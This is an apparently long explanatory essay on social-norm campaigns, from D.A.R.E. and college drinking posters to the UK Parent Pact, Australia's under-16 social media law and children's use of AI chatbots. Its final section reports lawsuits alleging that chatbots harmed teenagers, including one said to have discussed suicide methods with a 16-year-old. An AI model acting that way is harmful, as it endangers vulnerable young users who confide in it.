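Many of those young people had also taken Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.), which began in Los Angeles in 1983. A police officer taught a weekly class for 17 weeks. Its designers assumed that children try drugs because of peer pressure, so the course taught them to resist it and tried to raise their self-esteem. By 2007 it had reached 26 million American children, according to *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009).

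Researchers tested D.A.R.E. more often than almost any other school programme, and several later pooled the results. They measured its effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the average results of pupils with and without the course, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. *How effective is drug abuse resistance education?* (Ennett, Tobler and colleagues, 1994) found an average effect on drug use of 0.06 across eight careful evaluations. *Project D.A.R.E. outcome effectiveness revisited* (West and O'Neal, 2004) found 0.02, which was not distinguishable from zero. Pan and Bai found 0.05 across 20 studies. An effect of 0.05 means that the average D.A.R.E. pupil did better than about 52% of pupils without the course, compared with 50% if the course had no effect.

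The individual studies behind these averages are no more encouraging. The largest effect, 0.36, came from a study with only 28 pupils in its comparison group. Two studies with more than 4,000 pupils each found effects of 0.03 and 0.01, and the longest study, which lasted ten years, found a slightly negative effect. The comparison pupils in the ten-year study received their schools' ordinary drug education, so that study shows only that D.A.R.E. was no better than the usual lessons.

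The style of teaching may be one reason for the failure. Ennett and colleagues found that programmes in which pupils practised and discussed social skills did substantially better than D.A.R.E.'s officer-led lessons. The theory behind the course is also doubtful. Refusal skills help a child who does not want a drug and is about to give in, but they do little for one who is curious or wants to be more like the friends offering it. D.A.R.E. taught pupils to resist the norm among their peers but did little to change it.

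Parents and teachers liked the programme, and most school districts kept it through two decades of discouraging studies. Pan and Bai found a slightly larger effect, 0.10, on attitudes, self-esteem and relations with the police, and they think this may partly explain its popularity. In 2012 D.A.R.E.'s advisers recommended a different curriculum. According to *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum*, a study of that replacement, police forces now deliver D.A.R.E. to more than 1.2 million American pupils.

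### Telling students that others drink less

Campaigns against heavy drinking at American colleges avoided the mistake of the anti-drug advertisements by telling students that the behaviour was less common than it looked. They drew on research into pluralistic ignorance among students. Typical posters carried the message that most students at the college have four or fewer drinks at a party. By 2002, nearly half of the 746 colleges in one survey had tried some version of this, which was far cheaper than the small discussion groups that Schroeder and Prentice ran at Princeton.

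The first national comparison, *Perception and Reality* (Wechsler, Nelson and colleagues, 2003), used student surveys from 1997, 1999 and 2001 to compare 37 colleges that had run social-norm campaigns with 61 that had not. None of its seven measures of drinking fell at the campaign colleges. Two of them, the share of students who drank in a given month and the total amount they drank, rose there but not at the other colleges.

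Wesley Perkins, the sociologist who developed the method, called the study seriously flawed and said it ignored research in which campaigns had worked. *Perkins' Stance on Social Norms Receives Much Media Coverage* (2003), published by his employer, Hobart and William Smith Colleges, says that the 37 colleges had used the method for one year, which is a short time to change a norm. Colleges may also have started campaigns because their students' drinking was getting worse. Wechsler distrusted the evidence that the campaigns worked, partly because the alcohol industry had put millions of dollars into them and into research on them, according to *Studies Find Social Norms Strategy Reduces Drinking at Colleges*, also from Hobart and William Smith. The industry had reason to like a message that treats moderate drinking as normal.

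Random assignment can avoid the bias that arises when colleges choose whether to run campaigns. In *A Multisite Randomized Trial of Social Norms Marketing Campaigns*, DeJong, Schneider and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 18 colleges to run a campaign or not. Students at the campaign colleges drank less, both per week and at parties, than students at the other colleges, and came to think their peers drank less too. DeJong and colleagues (2009) repeated the trial at 14 more colleges, with surveys three years apart, in a paper subtitled *A Replication Failure*. They found that the campaigns changed neither what students believed about their peers' drinking nor how much they drank themselves. The researchers wondered whether campaigns work less well where many bars and shops near the campus sell alcohol. With so few colleges in each trial, a handful of unusual ones could also have produced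 either result.

Students first have to notice and believe a campaign's message, and then the new belief has to change what they do. The second trial failed at the first step. *An exploratory cluster randomised trial* (Moore, Williams and colleagues, 2013), which covered 50 halls of residence in Wales, shows how easily that can happen. Little more than half of the students found the messages credible, and 43% of those in halls without a campaign had seen the posters anyway. Only 15% of students answered the survey, so these figures are uncertain.

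A social-norms campaign at the University of Antwerp corrected students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but they went on drinking as much as before. *Process and outcome evaluation of a social norms approach intervention* compared them with students in Ghent, who had no campaign. Perhaps the average student's drinking matters little to someone who drinks with the same few friends every weekend and already knew how much those friends drank.

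In 2015 David Foxcroft and colleagues reviewed 70 randomised trials with about 45,000 students for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Most of the trials tested personal feedback, in which a student reports her drinking and sees how it compares with other students', and only a few tested mass campaigns. Four months or more afterwards, students who received information about norms had about 0.9 fewer drinks a week, from an average of 13.7. The effect is statistically clear, but Foxcroft and colleagues judged it too small to matter for policy. A college could reasonably disagree if the feedback costs almost nothing, since a 7% fall across thousands of students would mean many fewer drinks in total. But the figure comes mostly from personal feedback, so it is weak evidence that mass campaigns such as posters work.

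### The boomerang effect

Depending on the study, between a fifth and nearly half of students underestimate how much others drink. These students learn from an accurate poster that they drink less than is normal.

The clearest demonstration of what can happen next comes from a study of household electricity use. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, read the meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left notes on their doors giving each household's recent use, the neighbourhood average and some energy-saving tips. For a randomly chosen half of the households, the researchers also drew a smiling face by hand if the household had used less than average, or a frowning one if it had used more. The table gives average use in kilowatt-hours a day before the first note and in the week after it.

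| Households | Note | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Above average | Average and frowning face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average and smiling face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

After learning the neighbourhood average, heavy users cut back and light users used more. Among households that received the plain note, the 64 heavy users saved a total of about 78 kilowatt-hours a day, while the 79 light users used about 70 more. An evaluator who looked only at the whole neighbourhood would have concluded that the notes did nothing. With the faces added, the light users barely changed, and the total saving came to about 89 kilowatt-hours a day. Schultz and colleagues explain this by two kinds of norm. The average pulls both heavy and light users toward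 it, and the smiling face shows light users that their neighbours approve of their low use.

The experiment had no group of households without notes, so part of the rise may have happened anyway. A household that used little electricity in a given fortnight may have been away for some of it, and would use more afterwards with or without a note on its door. The smiling-face group provides a check, since its use should have risen for the same reason, and it rose much less. But a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap between the two groups of light users could be due to chance in the first week, and is only just statistically significant over the next three. The boomerang effect is probably real, but this famous example is weaker evidence for it than its reputation suggests.

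The remedy has held up better. The company Opower has sent energy reports with the comparison and the smiling face to more than 60 million households. Utilities usually tested the reports by sending them to a random half of their customers. In 2018, Schultz and colleagues put the average saving at 2% to 5% across more than 100 such schemes. When one large trial stopped the reports, about half of the saving remained.

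An energy company knows which households to praise, and personal feedback on drinking can also be tailored to each person. A poster in a corridor gives the same message to students who drink heavily and students who don't drink.

### Signs in the Petrified Forest

The average in the electricity experiment was good news for half the audience, but officials often publicise a norm that is bad news for everyone because they want people to take a problem seriously. For example, Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park used to warn visitors that thieves were taking 14 tons of its fossilised wood a year, mostly in small pieces.

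Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested that kind of message over five weekends. They laid marked pieces of wood along three paths, changed the sign at the start of each path every two hours, and counted the missing pieces. When the sign said that many past visitors had removed wood, people took 7.9% of the pieces. When it asked visitors not to remove wood, with a picture of a thief's hand under a red bar, they took 1.7%. With two gentler signs, people took 5.0% when told that most visitors had left the wood alone and 5.3% when asked to leave it.

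Cialdini and colleagues argue that a statement about how many people do something undesirable also conveys the message "Look at all the people who are doing it." Orwin and colleagues suspected the same mechanism in the anti-drug advertisements, but Cialdini and colleagues controlled who saw which message.

The study cannot show that the park's sign increased theft, though writers often cite it as proof, because Cialdini and colleagues compared four signs with one another and had no path without a sign. The sign lamenting theft may have been worse than no sign, or only worse than a plain request. The numbers were also small, with about 19 pieces taken under the worst sign and about 5 under the best. The statistical test treated each piece as a separate decision, although one family could have taken several. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that asking people not to do something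 works better than telling them how many others do it.

### Virginity pledges

The campaigns described so far sent messages to people who had not asked for them. In 1993 the Southern Baptist Church began a movement in which teenagers promised publicly not to have sex before marriage, and within a few years more than 2.5 million had made the pledge. Such a pledge should work because breaking a public promise is embarrassing and because those who make it can see that others have made it too.

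In 2001 the sociologists Peter Bearman and Hannah Brückner studied virginity pledges using a large national survey of American adolescents. Those who pledged started having sex about 18 months later, on average, than those who did not. But the pledge made a difference only in schools where some pupils, but not too many, had taken it. Pledgers had no group to belong to if almost nobody else had pledged, and the promise no longer set them apart if a large share had.

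Bearman and Brückner concluded that pledging abstinence worked as an identity, which has to be a little unusual to mean anything. Beyond a certain number, new recruits weakened the pledge's effect on those who had already taken it, which is the reverse of a tipping point. Teenagers who broke the pledge were also less likely than others to use contraception the first time they had sex.

The 18-month estimate depends on comparing pledgers with otherwise similar non-pledgers. Teenagers who pledge tend to be more religious and to disapprove more of sex before marriage, so many would have waited anyway. Bearman and Brückner adjusted for such differences statistically. In 2009 the public health researcher Janet Rosenbaum used the same survey with a stricter method. She began with people over 15 who, in 1995, had neither had sex nor pledged. By the next year, 289 had pledged. She matched them with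 645 who had not pledged but had given similar answers in 1995 about religion, sex, birth control and many other things.

Five years later the two groups did not differ in rates of premarital sex, age at first sex, or rates of sexually transmitted disease. The pledgers were less likely to use birth control, and 82% of them denied ever having pledged.

Rosenbaum gives the better estimate of what a pledge did for the average person who took it, because her two groups were similar before anyone pledged. Her study does not quite refute Bearman and Brückner, who found an effect only in certain schools and among younger teenagers. She had 289 pledgers, all older than 15, so she could easily have missed a delay confined to a few schools. But a national movement needs to affect its average member, and most of the apparent effect came from who chose to join. The number of signatures on a pledge is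 therefore poor evidence that anyone changed. It shows how many people were already inclined to do what the pledge asks, and perhaps how many were willing to say so.

### Why good intentions were not enough

In October 2002, after poor early results, the planners of the anti-drug campaign tried to correct it by testing every television advertisement before broadcast and concentrating on the harms of marijuana. Young people rated the newer advertisements more highly. Yet those who saw the most of them in early 2003 were more likely than others to have started using marijuana a year later, the only period in which that difference was significant. Elder and colleagues thought that testing messages beforehand helped the better drunk-driving campaigns, but the value of testing depends on what the test measures. Asking teenagers whether an advertisement is convincing will not reveal whether it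 also raises their estimate of how many classmates smoke marijuana.

When the unwanted behaviour really is common, an honest campaign has no reassuring figure to publish. It can still ask for the behaviour it wants, as the most effective sign in the Petrified Forest did, or report a trend. Schultz and colleagues cite early evidence that a low but fast-rising share of people doing something can motivate others to do it, while a high but falling share does not.

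The choice of comparison group matters as much as the figure. The economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn reanalysed Opower's data and found that its reports led some politically conservative households to use more electricity. These households already used more than their neighbours, gave nothing to environmental groups and did not pay for renewable energy. Schultz and colleagues suggest that the households saw saving energy as the norm of a group they wanted to distance themselves from. A university health office or a police officer in a classroom may have a similar problem, since the people whose behaviour most needs to change are often the least inclined to identify with the messenger's group.

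## Parents' pledges to delay smartphones

In February 2024 Daisy Greenwell, a British mother, wrote on Instagram that she did not want to give her eight-year-old daughter a smartphone. Classmates had begun to get them, and she felt trapped by the norm, so she asked whether other parents would delay with her. She and Clare Fernyhough set up a WhatsApp group, which filled its 1,023 places within a day. Two months later their group, Smartphone Free Childhood, had more than 60,000 followers, according to The Economist's *Are parents’ fears about kids on social media and smartphones overblown?*

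In September 2024 Greenwell and her husband, Joe Ryrie, launched the Parent Pact, a pledge not to give a child a smartphone before 14 or social media before 16. *Smartphones and Children's Mental Health* (Veramendi, 2026), a working paper from Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies, reports that more than 165,000 parents from over 15,600 schools across the UK had signed by early 2026, which is about ten parents per school.

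### A pledge within one school year

In the UK, 56% of 10-year-olds and 83% of 11-year-olds own a smartphone, according to *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Children start secondary school at 11, and much of their social life then moves into group chats. A parent who waits alone may leave her child out, even if most other parents would also prefer to wait.

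An experiment with more than 1,000 American university students, published in 2023 by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, measured this kind of trap in dollars. The researchers asked how much money students would need to deactivate an app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 and Instagram users $47. When the researchers asked about deactivating the app for other students at the university as well, the average TikTok user would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, and the average Instagram user $10. Usage alone would have suggested that students were glad to have the apps. These amounts may not carry over to parents, because the students were deciding about their own apps, and parents also buy phones to reach a child on the way home.

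The Parent Pact tries to help parents coordinate on a small scale. Parents who sign can see how many others in their child's class, school and county have signed, and can join a local WhatsApp group. The organisers told Veramendi that parents sign less to bind themselves than to give other families in the same year some evidence that they plan to wait. The small scale helps because a child without a phone mainly needs a few friends who don't have one either. Designated driving had a similar advantage, since friends going to a bar needed to coordinate only with each other.

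The *Parent Pact* from the British group Smartphone Free Childhood says that once a child knows classmates are waiting too, "the peer pressure instantly dissolves". This is plausible for a class with a dozen signatures, but a parent who finds only one learns that hardly anybody else is delaying. The pact asks parents to commit straight away, whereas Wait Until 8th, an American pledge, avoids this problem by taking effect only when ten families in a school year have signed.

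### Where parents signed

England has about 16,700 state primary schools. By June 2026, parents had signed the pact for at least a fifth of pupils in 372 of them. About 60% of schools had at least one sign-up, but in the median school among those, 2% of pupils were signed up. In an average school of about 280 pupils, that is five or six children across seven year groups.

Headteachers' support did not guarantee that parents would sign. In May 2024 the primary headteachers of St Albans, a city north of London, jointly urged parents to delay smartphones. Two years later, sign-up rates ranged from 40% at one of the city's schools to zero at two others. Veramendi reports that success depends more on having one motivated parent than on school policy, and that campaigns stall when that parent seems to be judging the others.

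The best-known success is Cunningham Hill Junior School in St Albans, where smartphone ownership among final-year pupils fell from 75% to 12% within a year. The headteacher says it was 3% in the next year's class, compared with 73% of children of that age nationally. But parents signed the pledge for only 38% of the school's pupils, so many families must have delayed without signing. Before the pledge existed, the school had also asked parents to wait, so it is hard to say how much the pledge added.

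Nobody has measured phone ownership across the other schools with many signatures. National ownership has hardly changed. Veramendi puts it at 58% of 10-year-olds and 89% of 11-year-olds in autumn 2024, and the small decline since then could be due to differences between samples.

### Children's mental health in signing schools

Veramendi examined whether children did better at schools where many parents signed. He defined signing schools as those where parents had signed up at least 20% of pupils, and 329 of these had complete records from 2019 to 2026. He assumed that a school's tipping point lay below the share at Cunningham Hill, where smartphone ownership had collapsed, so he set the threshold at half that share.

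A simple comparison with other schools would mislead, because signing schools are much richer. Only 10.5% of their pupils receive free school meals, a common measure of poverty, compared with 26% in schools where fewer than 5% signed. For each signing school, Veramendi therefore picked the three most similar schools from about 12,000 with few signatures. He matched them on size, local deprivation, free school meals and the level of mental health need in each year from 2021 to 2023. He then calculated

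effect = (change in signing schools) − (change in matched schools)

with February 2024 as the dividing line.

He applied this to two measures. The first is the number of pupils whom schools record as having social, emotional and mental health needs, such as anxiety, conduct problems and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The second is the number of nearby families who receive a disability benefit for a child with a psychiatric condition. Government caseworkers decide who gets the benefit, so a school cannot change this number by classifying its pupils differently.

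Recorded need rose in the signing schools, but by less than in the matched schools, and was 2.9 pupils per 1,000, or about 8%, lower than expected. A rough calculation from the published figures gives 25 pupils per 1,000 in 2021–2023 and 33 after the movement began, when almost 36 would have been expected. In a school of 280 pupils, the difference is less than one child. Benefit claims were 3.0 per 1,000 children, or 6%, lower than expected, which is about 480 claims across 330 school neighbourhoods.

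Veramendi also looked at placebo outcomes, which a smartphone pledge should not affect. If these had fallen too, some other difference between the places would probably have been the cause.

| Measure | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health need recorded by schools | −8.2% | −13.9% to −2.6% |
| Psychiatric disability claims, ages 5–15 | −6.0% | −9.4% to −2.7% |
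| Claims, ages 5–10 | −8.7% | −13.4% to −4.1% |
| Claims, ages 11–15 | −3.9% | −7.8% to −0.1% |
| Claims for behavioural conditions | −10.3% | −15.4% to −5.1% |
| Placebo: autism recorded by schools | +0.5% | −6.0% to +7.0% |
| Placebo: claims for developmental conditions | −2.2% | −6.0% to +1.7% |
| Placebo: adult depression | +0.6% | −0.4% to +1.5% |

The placebos barely changed. The larger fall among younger children also fits the theory, because most children over 11 already had a phone when the movement began, so the pact could not delay it. Veramendi also drew 200 random sets of schools with few signatures and treated each set as if its parents had signed. None showed as large a fall in claims as the schools where parents had actually signed.

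The effect also grew gradually with the number of signatures, without a sudden jump like the one in Centola and colleagues' naming game. Claims were 3.6% lower where at least 10% had signed, 6.0% lower at 20% and 7.7% lower at 30%. The benefits did not seem to spread to neighbouring schools. If those schools had picked up the norm, Veramendi's estimates would have been smaller when comparing signing schools with others in the same district, but they were not.

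### Other explanations

Matching on income and past need cannot remove every difference between parents who organise a pledge and parents who don't. Like the teenagers who took virginity pledges, many of these parents would have waited anyway. Veramendi argues that general parental engagement could explain the results only if it mostly affected children aged 5 to 10, reduced only these kinds of need and began in 2024.

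If fewer parents sought diagnoses, that could meet all three conditions without any change in children's health. Parents fill in the benefit claim and can press a school to assess a child. A parent who joins a campaign that blames screens for tantrums and poor concentration may put away the tablet and wait instead of seeking an ADHD diagnosis. That would reduce behavioural claims for young children without changing claims for autism or adult depression. It would look the same in the data as a real improvement in children's health.

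The timing also weakens the case that the pact reduced claims. Claims were already about 4% lower than expected in 2024, but three of that year's four quarterly counts came before the pact opened for signatures in September. There is weak evidence that the fall began even before February 2024. Parents' groups were active from that February, and some parents were looking for simpler phones in 2023, so an early effect is not impossible. But children usually keep the benefit for years, so the total should respond slowly.

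The size of the effect raises a similar doubt. Because the total number of awards changes slowly, Veramendi calculates that new awards for behavioural conditions among children aged 5 to 10 must have fallen by roughly 40%, which he takes as a sign that the true effect is much larger than 6%. But most children under 11 have no smartphone. If a third of them would have had one, and half the families in a signing school delayed, the pact kept a phone from about one child in six. For the pact to explain the fall, those children would have to account for 40% of new awards, unless their classmates benefited too.

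Some of the results depend on the method. Veramendi repeated the analysis as if the movement had begun in February 2022 and found a false fall in claims of 1.2 per 1,000, over a third of the actual estimate and just short of statistical significance. Claims in these areas may therefore already have been growing more slowly than elsewhere. Comparing behavioural with developmental claims in the same areas, which removes any trend the two types share, still showed a fall in behavioural claims of about 9%. The school result is less certain because two alternative methods gave smaller estimates whose margins of error include zero. The gap between age groups is also uncertain because the groups' intervals overlap and the gap narrows in comparisons within districts.

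Smartphone Free Childhood supplied the sign-up counts, which are public, and had no role in the analysis, though Greenwell and the headteacher of Cunningham Hill commented on the draft. A more important limitation is that the data end two years after the movement began, before most of the children it was meant to protect had turned 14. The study is much better evidence than a count of signatures, and it makes some benefit plausible in places where many parents sign, but it does not establish that delaying phones caused an improvement of 6% to 8%.

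### The dispute over harm from phones

The pact reflects a wider claim that smartphones harm children. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case for it in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*, which recommends no smartphones before 14, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and more unsupervised play. Young people's mental health began to worsen in many rich countries in the early 2010s, as smartphones spread. In England, the share of children aged 8 to 16 with a probable mental disorder rose from 12.5% in 2017 to 20.3% in 2023.

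Critics reply that correlation does not show causation. *The Flawed Narrative Driving Tech Bans for Kids* (2026), published by ITIF, an American think tank partly funded by technology companies, calls the premises behind Haidt's norms flawed. Brookman-Byrne's *Supporting children's mental health in the smartphone era* (2026) favors safer online services but argues that phones and social media are not the most important influences on mental health.

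Studies that follow individual children give some support to both sides. National Elf Service's *Should we wait until age 13 before giving our kids a smartphone?* describes an American study in which children who owned a smartphone at 12 had worse mental health and sleep and were more often obese. Children who got their first phone after 12 had more psychological and sleep problems a year later, after adjusting for their earlier condition. But getting a phone earlier was not linked to more depression, and parents may buy a phone when other things in a child's life are changing.

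School phone bans offer a cleaner test, because pupils do not choose them. By late 2025, 35 American states had laws or policies on phones in schools (Prinstein and Evans, 2026, *Cell Phone Policies in Schools*). *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* (Saffer, 2026) used a survey of about 11,500 teenagers a year and found no evidence that state bans improved mental health, though it had little data from after the bans began. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.3 million American pupils and found that locking phones in pouches added the equivalent of one to two weeks of learning a year, a small gain at low cost.

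School bans may miss most of children's phone use. ProMarket's *School smartphone bans show no effect on youth mental health* (2026) points out that bans reduce phone use at school, but that no study has found a fall in use over the whole week. Veramendi makes the same point in arguing for delayed ownership, which also covers evenings and weekends. If he is right, pledges could help where school bans do not, but the weak results for school bans are not evidence that pledges work.

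The dispute over the evidence matters more for laws than for pledges, because a law also binds families who disagree with it. A parent who has pledged to delay a phone can change her mind, for example when her child starts travelling alone.

### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail can be fined, but children and parents face no penalty. By mid-December platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

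Surveys suggest the law is less effective than that number makes it look. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents shortly before the law took effect and again about three months later (*Early days, early insights*, 2026).

| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
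| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents who thought accounts were common among their child's peers | 73.4% | 60.0% |
| Parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

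Most children who kept their accounts did so with little effort. Half of those who still had one said that a platform had not yet asked them to prove their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 11% said their parents had helped them get round the limit. The regulator, eSafety, found in an earlier compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed. Children also used messaging services and online games more often after the law.

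The share of children who thought that most others their age used social media fell by 11 points, while actual use fell by only about 4. The law may have changed people's idea of what is normal, as the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage seems to have done in America. That might reduce use later, since parents who feel less pressure can say no more easily. But the growing number of parents who don't know about their children's use suggests that children may also have become more secretive. If the belief that fewer children use social media depends on secrecy, it may not last once children tell each other what they use.

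There was no comparison group, and the debate around the law could have changed perceptions by itself. The Parent Pact tries to remove parents' worry that their child will be left out if they do not follow other parents, but this worry did not become less common (27.7% before and 28.4% after).

Later figures do not show a large improvement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, reports a study that found 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 still using social media six months after the law took effect. In December 2026, Meta said the law had affected 1.5 million teenage accounts in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. That count is weak evidence of how many children have stopped using social media, because children can open new accounts or watch videos without one.

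Enforcement has been slow. By late May 2026 the regulator had not fined any platform for breaching the age limit, according to The Nightly's *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban*. In August, MLex (2026) reported that a Senate inquiry was considering a bill to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. The regulator told the inquiry that it would probably lose in court, because it could not force companies to hand over documents that might prove a breach. Reddit and a campaign group are also challenging the law in Australia's High Court.

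Seat belt laws are a more instructive comparison for the age limit than the underage drinking laws the Australian government has cited. Belt use rose when police could see the offence and drivers expected a fine. A child's account is much harder to see, and the companies that could detect it gain from keeping the user. More than half of the children covered by the age limit already had accounts when it began. Acemoglu and Jackson's model suggests that people will often ignore a law so far from existing behaviour when the authorities can detect few breaches themselves. Better age checks could still improve compliance, and the surveys so far mostly reflect a law that platforms had only partly carried out.

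### The British pilots

Britain has moved from advice towards compulsion. On 8 June 2026 the government announced its first guidance on screen use for children aged 5 to 16 (Department for Education, *New guidance on screen use for children aged 5–16*, 2026). A week later the Prime Minister announced a ban on social media for under-16s, which the government plans to enforce from 2027.

The government had meanwhile paid for a trial of three restrictions on teenagers' social media use, which Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes. Savanta, a research company, interviewed 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents before and after the trial, which lasted through May. Some families limited each app to 15 minutes a day, some blocked social media from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and some removed the apps. A control group changed nothing. WhatsApp and YouTube stayed available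 to everyone.

Families found the night-time curfew easiest to enforce, linked it most consistently with better sleep, and were most likely to continue it voluntarily. The 15-minute limit cut conversations short and had the lowest compliance of the three. Removing the apps helped teenagers concentrate and spend time with their families, but it cut them off from friends the most, and many thought it too extreme to keep up. In every group, some teenagers switched to laptops or old phones.

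Savanta concluded that restrictions seemed more likely to have a lasting effect when families had practical guidance and saw the rules as a shared norm rather than something imposed on them individually. Teenagers also thought a rule was fairer if it applied to everyone. But the trial did not test a collective rule, because participants' friends kept using social media as usual, so the finding reflects only what families said would help. Participants had also volunteered, some switched to an easier restriction than the one they had been given, and Savanta did not independently check their phone use.

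A better test, the IRL Trial led by the Born in Bradford research programme, is under way. It randomly assigns restrictions to entire school classes, so a teenager's classmates face the same limits. If shared restrictions reduce the feeling of being left out, the trial's results should show it.

Participants in the pilots also thought young people would accept limits more readily if parents introduced them early and gradually, rather than after habits had formed. The Parent Pact has this advantage because it asks families to wait before buying a phone, whereas the Australian law told children to give up accounts they already had. Pledges could also cover decisions that laws leave to parents. Britain's planned ban would make the pact's promise on social media compulsory, including for families in the many schools where almost nobody signed. Parents would remain free to buy an 11-year-old a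 smartphone, and that decision would still depend on what other parents in the class do.

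## Children's use of AI chatbots and companions

Parents usually know whether their child owns a phone, but they are much less likely to know whether the child uses a chatbot, which can be opened on a school laptop, a family tablet or a friend's phone. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet many younger children have used them or AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), based on a survey of 1,211 young Americans, reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films, games and apps for families.

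Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports on a separate survey of 1,204 American children in March 2026. Of those aged 9 to 17, 86% used AI in some form and 24% used it daily. Among users, 85% had used it for schoolwork, 57% for advice about their health or body, 49% for advice about their future and 37% to discuss feelings or personal problems. In Britain, Ofcom found that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 used AI. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the American survey counted AI summaries in search results.

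Estimates of how many young people use AI for company range from 11% to 72%. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes one of the newest surveys, which Gallup conducted with more than 16,000 people in 16 countries. Its respondents were 15 to 22, so some were adults. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers another, a survey of 5,500 American students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. The highest estimate is also the oldest, from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025).

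| Source | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | UK, ages 8–17 | Had used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend | 11% |
| Gallup, in Gault | 16 countries, ages 15–22 | Had used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | US AI users, ages 9–17 | Had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| JED Foundation, in NPR | US students, ages 9–17 | Used AI for schoolwork, and also for company or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two thirds |
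| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US teenagers | Had used an AI companion at least once | 72% |

A child who once told ChatGPT about a bad day would count in some of these rows but not others. Few children would go to a chatbot first about feelings or personal problems. In the March survey, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. For schoolwork, 23% would ask a chatbot first.

### Evidence of benefit and harm

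Some uses help children. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he has chatbots write practice questions, which he answers himself. Before a chemistry test, he also repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he would be OK. Of the children in the March survey who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. Among those who were often or sometimes lonely, 48% said this.

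AI chatbots can do pupils' thinking for them. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and that nearly two thirds of those, which would be a little under half of all teenagers, use it in ways that hand over critical thinking. The survey covered habits and did not test what the teenagers had learned.

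The worst reported harms are deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son. We cannot tell from these cases how common serious harm is. In the March survey, 17% of chatbot users had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of these had told a trusted adult.

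Surveys consistently show that children who use AI more are lonelier. In the March survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. The JED Foundation found more suicidal thoughts and attempts among students who turned to AI when in distress. None of these surveys can show whether AI makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that early results from other research suggest both.

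An experiment with general ChatGPT users gives some evidence that AI use can increase loneliness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 people to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. The effect on loneliness was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it persisted two weeks after people went back to AI. Most participants mainly used AI for work and similar tasks, and some said that without it they had asked other people for help. No comparable experiment on children seems to exist, but if they respond in the same way, using chatbots for homework may affect loneliness as well as learning, because children may ask their parents for help less often.

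### Campaigns and what they ask for

Fairplay, an American charity that opposes marketing to children, aims its AI campaign mainly at schools, companies and legislators. *Childhood Made by Humans* calls for schools to stop using generative AI products for five years. During that time, school leaders would test whether the products are safe, help pupils learn and respect the role of teachers, and would keep out any that failed. Fairplay has also asked YouTube to bar AI-generated videos from its children's service, and it promotes a model law that would treat chatbots as products whose makers are liable for harm. Only one part of the campaign asks families to change what they do, by warning parents against dolls, plush animals and robots with a chatbot inside.

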